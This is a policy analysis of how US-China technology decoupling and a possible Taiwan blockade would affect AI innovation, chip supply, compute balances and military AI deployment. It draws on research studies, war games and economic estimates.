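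The way a state buys technology matters as much as the amount it spends. Howell and colleagues compared two kinds of research award that the US Air Force gave to small companies between 2017 and 2019. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In an open competition, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Evaluators ranked the proposals and funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were similar, so the award probably caused any later differences between them.

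| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No gain |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No gain |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | No gain |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | Higher |

The sample was 2,283 firms that had never won such an award. Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that does not explain the whole difference, because open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Anduril's first government contract was an open award.

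In a crisis, officials might prefer conventional orders because they would know what had run out and want identical replacements fast. This would make Premise 5 more plausible. But war does not always lead officials to prefer conventional orders. Ukraine's armed forces let start-ups test new drones at the front and improve them quickly, which resembles an open competition. Open awards also work partly by showing investors that a company's civilian technology has a military buyer, so they would do less good if a financial crash had left investors with no money.

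### Why Chinese surveillance firms became more inventive

Chinese facial-recognition companies provide the strongest evidence against premise 5. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) matched the companies to their police contracts and used each police agency's capacity to collect surveillance video to estimate how much data a contract provided. They compared how companies' software output changed after data-rich and data-poor contracts, and found that the data-rich contracts led companies to develop significantly more software for commercial customers.

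A company can use the same data and trained algorithms for several products. Software that learns to recognise faces in police video can also control the entrance to an office. The police had far more video than any private company, so the contracts gave companies access to data they could not easily have bought.

This advantage depends on how similar the military and civilian tasks are. Video from a city street is useful for many products, but recordings of missiles are less useful to a retailer, and an army is more likely to keep them secret. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), warned that demand from a surveillance state could distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses. More inventions by facial-recognition companies could mean fewer in medicine or manufacturing.

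The companies also had good access to foreign technology for most of the 2010s. The United States did not put SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on its Entity List until October 2019. The research therefore shows that state demand can help security firms innovate, but not that it can still help them after they lose access to foreign technology.

### What export controls did to American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. It found that these suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not cover. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell. The paper found no sign that they had moved their supply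 chains to the United States or friendly countries.

These losses reduce the money available for research, and a longer cut-off could also reduce innovation. That would fit ITIF's estimate that full decoupling could cut the American chip industry's research spending by about a quarter. But strong demand elsewhere can hide or outweigh the damage. Nvidia raised its research spending from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, although export controls had restricted its Chinese sales. It could do this because American companies were buying every chip it could supply. If a crisis also ended the AI boom, Nvidia would lose Chinese sales without strong American demand to make up for them.

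### When premise 5 is likely to be true

The evidence does not support premise 5 as a general rule. State funding often increases invention, and Skydio survived the loss of its only battery supplier. The premise is plausible when a firm loses an input it cannot replace in time, or when state funding does not make up for the research money it loses from commercial sales. Secret work and orders for a fixed design would make either problem worse.

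These conditions are more likely for some companies than for others.

| Type of firm | Demand if the crisis brings fear of war | Capacity to invent |
|---|---|---|
| American drone makers | Rises sharply | Falls while they replace Chinese parts, then probably recovers |
| American AI laboratories | Rises, but from a small base | Depends mainly on private investors |
| American chip designers | Changes little | Falls if Chinese sales and the AI boom end together |
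| Chinese drone and surveillance firms | Rises if the state can pay | Falls with foreign sales, though state data may help |
| Chinese military software firms | Rises | Limited by chips, but helped by domestic open-weight models |

Premise 5 is therefore most likely to be true in the first year or two of a sudden, general cut-off, and for companies that make physical products. After that, new suppliers and government research money could restore the companies' capacity to innovate. A financial crash would delay this recovery, because neither investors nor governments could easily pay for it.

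### Faster fielding of less-tested systems

If armed forces want more AI while companies invent less, they might simply put existing systems into use sooner. An army deciding whether to test a system for another month has to compare two costs:

test for longer if (reduction in the chance of failure × cost of a failure) > cost of a month's delay

Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious failure by 2 percentage points, and such a failure would do 100 units of harm. The testing would then prevent 2 units of expected harm. If a month's delay is expected to do 1 unit of harm in peacetime, the army keeps testing, but if fear of war raises that to 3, it puts the system into use.

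A commander who expects a much better model next year has a reason to wait before deploying the current one, but loses that reason if progress stalls. Engineers, however, would have more time to test a system and learn its faults if it stayed the same for three years. An arms race with less innovation could therefore involve hasty decisions at first and more familiar technology later.

The United States had already lowered some barriers to fielding military AI before any crisis. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46. The strategy memorandum of January 2026 called for the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for military work. A Pentagon directive still requires senior officials to review most weapons that can choose and attack targets without further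 human input, but officials can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Armies also have strong reasons to avoid unreliable systems. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating with a high degree of automation shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calls it "plausible but highly conditional" that wars not involving two great powers would lead to the hasty use of unsafe AI. The risk depends on how much speed or performance an army would gain by giving up safety, and on whether that gain outweighs its preference for predictable weapons. A crisis between the United States and China would raise the stakes, but the same two conditions would apply.

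Demand does not guarantee fast deployment either. The Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but reportedly fielded only hundreds. Shortages of batteries and magnets would slow such programmes further. They would not hold up software in the same way, since GenAI.mil can offer a new model to three million people as soon as officials approve it. The risk of premature use is therefore greatest for AI that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or plans operations. A crisis would make officers want those tools immediately, and suppliers have seen from the Anthropic dispute that asking for limits on how the tools are used can harm a company.

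## A blockade of Taiwan as the most severe case

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would test the five premises much harder than the 2025 tariff fights did. It would bring the United States and China close to war and stop the supply of most of the world's AI chips. Armed forces would want more AI while the companies that build it ran short of hardware.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) considered a total blockade unlikely, because it could escalate into war without giving China control of the island. It thought rising friction without a major crisis was the most likely scenario for the next five years, and estimated that this friction would reduce world output by about 0.2 percent in the first year.

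### What would stop, and when

China could begin with a quarantine, using its coast guard rather than warships to stop vessels bound for Taiwan and calling this a customs inspection. At the event recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a blockade is an act of war under international law but a quarantine is not. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could present either one as domestic law enforcement.

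A full blockade by air and sea would stop chip exports at once. The chip factories would then run short of electricity. Taiwan imports about 98 percent of its energy, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas, of which it can store only a few weeks' supply, and another 30 percent comes from coal. Fox News quotes the think tank's warning that power generation could halve within weeks, forcing the government to choose between supplying hospitals and supplying chipmakers.

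CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade, most of them simulating 20 weeks. It also calculated what would happen if no ships got through. The table combines that calculation with CSIS's estimate for gas, as reported by Taiwan News, and Bloomberg Economics' estimate for chip stocks.

| Time without deliveries | Effect |
|---|---|
| About 10 days | Taiwan's natural gas runs out in most cases |
| A few weeks | Manufacturers around the world use up their stocks of chips |
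| Week 9 | Coal runs out and electricity falls to 20 percent of its normal level |
| Week 26 | Oil runs out and electricity falls to 16 percent |

Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) explains that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops when Taiwan's electricity falls to 20 percent of its normal level. The outcome depends heavily on preparation and on what the United States does. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have about 80 percent of its electricity in week eight of a blockade. In one war game, American and Taiwanese convoys restored electricity from 35 percent to its normal level within 20 weeks, but lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

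If the blockade ended with the fabs intact, restarting exports could still take months. A war that destroyed the fabs would do far more lasting damage. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far more pessimistic one that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

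### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ widely. Bloomberg Economics puts it at 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, based on factory capacity in 2024. ITIF (2025) cites 92 percent, from a 2023 paper for the US International Trade Commission. New factories elsewhere may explain some of the difference, but the two estimates probably also rest on different definitions of "most advanced." The higher figure is closer to the truth for AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's.

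The dependence extends beyond TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Even if an American fab made the processor, Nvidia could still lack other parts of the system.

### What existing chips and new factories could supply

Data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, certainly an overestimate, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. Companies usually replace AI chips because better ones are available, and a blockade would remove that reason.

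However, the stock would stop growing. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thought a shortage of chips, not of electricity, was holding back the construction of AI data centres. New data centres could therefore be finished and connected to power but left without chips.

TSMC's factories in Arizona are the main alternative for American companies:

- **First fab:** It was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC's original plan, from 2020, was for 20,000 wafers a month.
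- **Second fab:** TSMC is aiming for volume production of more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports.
- **Third fab:** TSMC plans to start installing equipment in September 2027. If it takes as long as the second fab, it could reach volume production in the second half of 2028.
- **Fourth and fifth fabs:** Workers were preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December and has given no production date.

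TSMC has committed $265 billion to the United States, part of it for at least four more fabs and packaging plants that it announced in July (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term. Taiwan News cites a more cautious estimate from a New York Times investigation, that the country could have 20 percent of advanced capacity by 2030. It also reports that TSMC's first American-made AI chip had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the stage that joins a processor to its memory. Until plants outside Taiwan can package chips in large quantities, a blockade would also limit what Arizona could supply.

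Japan could help less with AI. TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, which began production at the end of 2024, makes older kinds of chips for products such as cars and cameras. In 2024 TSMC planned for its two Kumamoto factories together to process more than 100,000 wafers a month, but many of those wafers would be for chips that are useless for training models. The Japanese company Rapidus hopes to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, but it has never done so.

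A blockade in early 2027 would leave American companies with one advanced TSMC fab outside Taiwan, plus whatever Intel and Samsung could add. By 2030, losing Taiwan's fabs would still be serious but much easier to survive.

### The economic loss

China's economy would probably suffer more than America's. The table gives estimated losses of output, which for Bloomberg Economics means the first year.

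| Scenario and source | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade (Bloomberg Economics, February 2026) | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| War between the United States and China (same) | 40% | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022) | – | 16% | 11% | – |

The third estimate comes from a confidential industry report described in the New York Times investigation. Bloomberg Economics assumed that factories would cut output in line with the shortage of chips, so large stockpiles would reduce the losses. Its figure for the United States in a war excludes shortages of Chinese minerals and magnets, and a crash in AI shares could also worsen the damage.

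In a war, output would fall much more in South Korea (23 percent), Japan (14.7 percent) and the European Union (10.9 percent) than in the United States. To rebuild their supply, American companies would need memory chips, chemicals and machines from these allies.

### Which side would lose more AI capacity

The claim that the West would suffer more is more plausible for AI than for the economy as a whole. American companies buy far more of Taiwan's AI chips than Chinese companies do, so they would lose more new compute. But they would also start with several times as much installed compute as Chinese companies. The essay on war timelines suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage, because it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. A commenter on another online post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, suggests instead that China could catch up by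 cutting off America's supply from Taiwan.

A simple calculation shows how both could be right at different times. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and Chinese companies have 15, which is close to Rhodium Group's peacetime projections for 2027. The Chinese companies rent five of their units abroad and lose them when the crisis begins. After that, 10 percent of each side's chips fail every year, and China adds 10 units a year from its own factories. The United States adds either nothing or 20 units a year.

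| Years into the blockade | United States, no new chips | United States, 20 new units a year | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 1 | 90 | 110 | 19 | 4.7 to 5.8 times |
| 2 | 81 | 119 | 27 | 3.0 to 4.4 times |
| 3 | 73 | 127 | 34 | 2.1 to 3.7 times |

The gap first widens, from about 7 times to 10 times, and then shrinks. With no new American chips, China would overtake the United States in the seventh year. A blockade is unlikely to last that long, but a war that destroyed the fabs could have the same effect.

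The United States would have lost 90 to 110 units of expected compute after the first year if its stock would otherwise have doubled to 200 units. That is several times China's entire stock. The United States would lose more compute than China but still have more left. The Chinese government might care most about the loss, while American planners might care most about how quickly their lead was shrinking.

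The invented figures are sensitive to China's own production. Ten units a year may be too high, since Chinese fabs would lose foreign servicing and might be attacked. If fighting spread to data centres, the installed stock would also be at risk.

### Whether access to Taiwan's chips deters an attack

Many people believe that Taiwan's chip industry protects it as a "silicon shield", because China and the United States would both lose too much if the factories stopped. Some critics of export controls, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, therefore argue that China has less to lose by attacking if it cannot buy Taiwan's best chips. A blockade might even become more attractive, because it would deny the United States chips that China could not get anyway.

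*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) revises the idea of the shield by attributing deterrence to TSMC's whole network of suppliers. TSMC's factories depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, which the suppliers would withhold from a conqueror. If TSMC could make its chips using only Taiwanese supplies, the paper argues, China would have a reason to invade, since it could capture the factories and run them. In this account, deterrence depends on goods that China can't replace rather than on the total volume of trade.

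Their argument explains why China would gain little by capturing the fabs. It is a weaker reason not to blockade them, because a government can deprive a rival of chips without making any itself.

The first of two main objections to the claim that controls weaken deterrence is that China's motives are mostly political. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that the Communist Party wanted to rule Taiwan long before the AI boom, and that Xi has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators have also considered banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. The article argues that a government planning to seize Taiwan for its chips would not be trying to do without them. But such a ban, whatever its purpose, would make a blockade less damaging to China. The policy is also unsettled, since China's draft export rules of October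 2026 would make it easier to send chip designs to foreign fabs.

The other objection is that earlier controls have already removed most of this access. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and in November 2024 it stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China has not attacked Taiwan since, though a few years of peace are weak evidence about a rare event. Apart from licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, little access remains for further controls to remove.

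China would still have a lot to lose. Its manufacturers buy ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machines, and these account for much of the 8.9 percent loss in a blockade. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade also passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to the CSIS figures in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Controls on AI chips therefore probably weaken deterrence only slightly. A much wider break in trade could weaken it more if China had absorbed the loss before deciding whether to attack.

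### What players did in AI race games

No country has blockaded the main source of a rival's AI chips, so researchers have used games to explore what might happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country.

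Each turn represented two years. A team could take two policy actions that it invented, such as imposing a blockade or proposing a treaty, and divided its research effort among technologies on a chart. The teams chose without knowing what the others had decided, and could keep some actions secret. A facilitator then determined the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technologies on the chart were AI systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

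Afterwards, the three main facilitators separately listed the patterns they remembered, and a colleague helped them group the lists into 12 themes. One theme was that disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and caused instability and mistrust. In a typical example, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, American companies' research slowed, and the American response reduced global stability even though the two sides contained the conflict.

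Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded mainly to obtain compute. The invasions set American companies back significantly, and in some games China restarted the factories. The facilitators found that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave teams a strong reason to deploy advanced AI hastily.

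These games can reveal possibilities but can't show how likely they are. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules treated chips as one part of a team's research capacity, alongside researchers and data, so a loss of chips was always likely to slow progress rather than stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed TSMC's Arizona factories would open earlier than the company's schedule at the time suggested, so a real disruption would be worse than the one in the games.

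The players were mostly in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, and many worked on AI or were training to. When they had China invade for compute, they may have been expressing their own view of what matters, so their choices are hardly evidence against the view that China's motives are political.

Five of the CSIS games tested military escalation more directly by letting players choose how far to escalate. Most were reluctant, but they made small escalations to send a signal, and their opponents responded in kind. In all five games, naval forces ended up firing on each other. CSIS designed the games around a blockade, so they do not show how likely one is, but they support the finding about instability.

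### Slower research and more pressure to field weapons

Frontier research would probably slow on both sides. Based on Parrack's estimate of how compute affects research speed, American research would be roughly 26 to 34 percent slower after one year of the blockade in the earlier example than without it, and 46 to 56 percent slower after two years. This assumes that the American stock of compute would otherwise have doubled every year. Progress would continue, because researchers could still improve their methods and use the chips they had.

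Laboratories might slow further if investors withdrew or if the government took over some of their compute for the war effort. China would immediately lose rented compute and imported chips, so its frontier research would probably slow sooner. That research might then recover as China's own chip factories expanded.

The pressure to field military AI would rise at the same time. In 2024 Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of uncrewed vessels and aircraft if China attacked. In a blockade, armed forces would immediately need these drones, and software to track ships, find targets and plan convoys. Running a finished model takes much less compute than training its successor, so they could use more AI even while research slowed.

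The American armed forces might not get as many weapons as they wanted. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of less advanced chips, the kind that many drones use, by 31 percent. If a war also stopped Chinese exports, another 32 percent of the capacity for these chips would be unavailable to other countries. American drone makers would face this shortage on top of the lack of batteries and magnets, so the armed forces might add AI to existing equipment first.

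Most of the premises would hold in this case. The cuts would be sudden and deep, each side would have less trade left to protect, and contact between their researchers would probably end. Military demand would rise while many companies lost inputs they could not quickly replace. Yet the race to build the most capable model would probably slow, while the race to field military AI would probably speed up, at least in effort and haste. The overall race would therefore seem to have eased if judged by the pace of new frontier models, but to have become much more intense if judged by secrecy, hostile measures and skipped testing.

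An overall judgment would have to weigh the danger of an uncontrollable superintelligence against the danger of a mistaken attack or a war that nobody can stop. Slower research might reduce the first danger, unless secrecy and fear led laboratories to abandon safety work faster than the chip shortage slowed them down. It would do little to reduce the second, because two nuclear powers would already be using existing AI in their confrontation.
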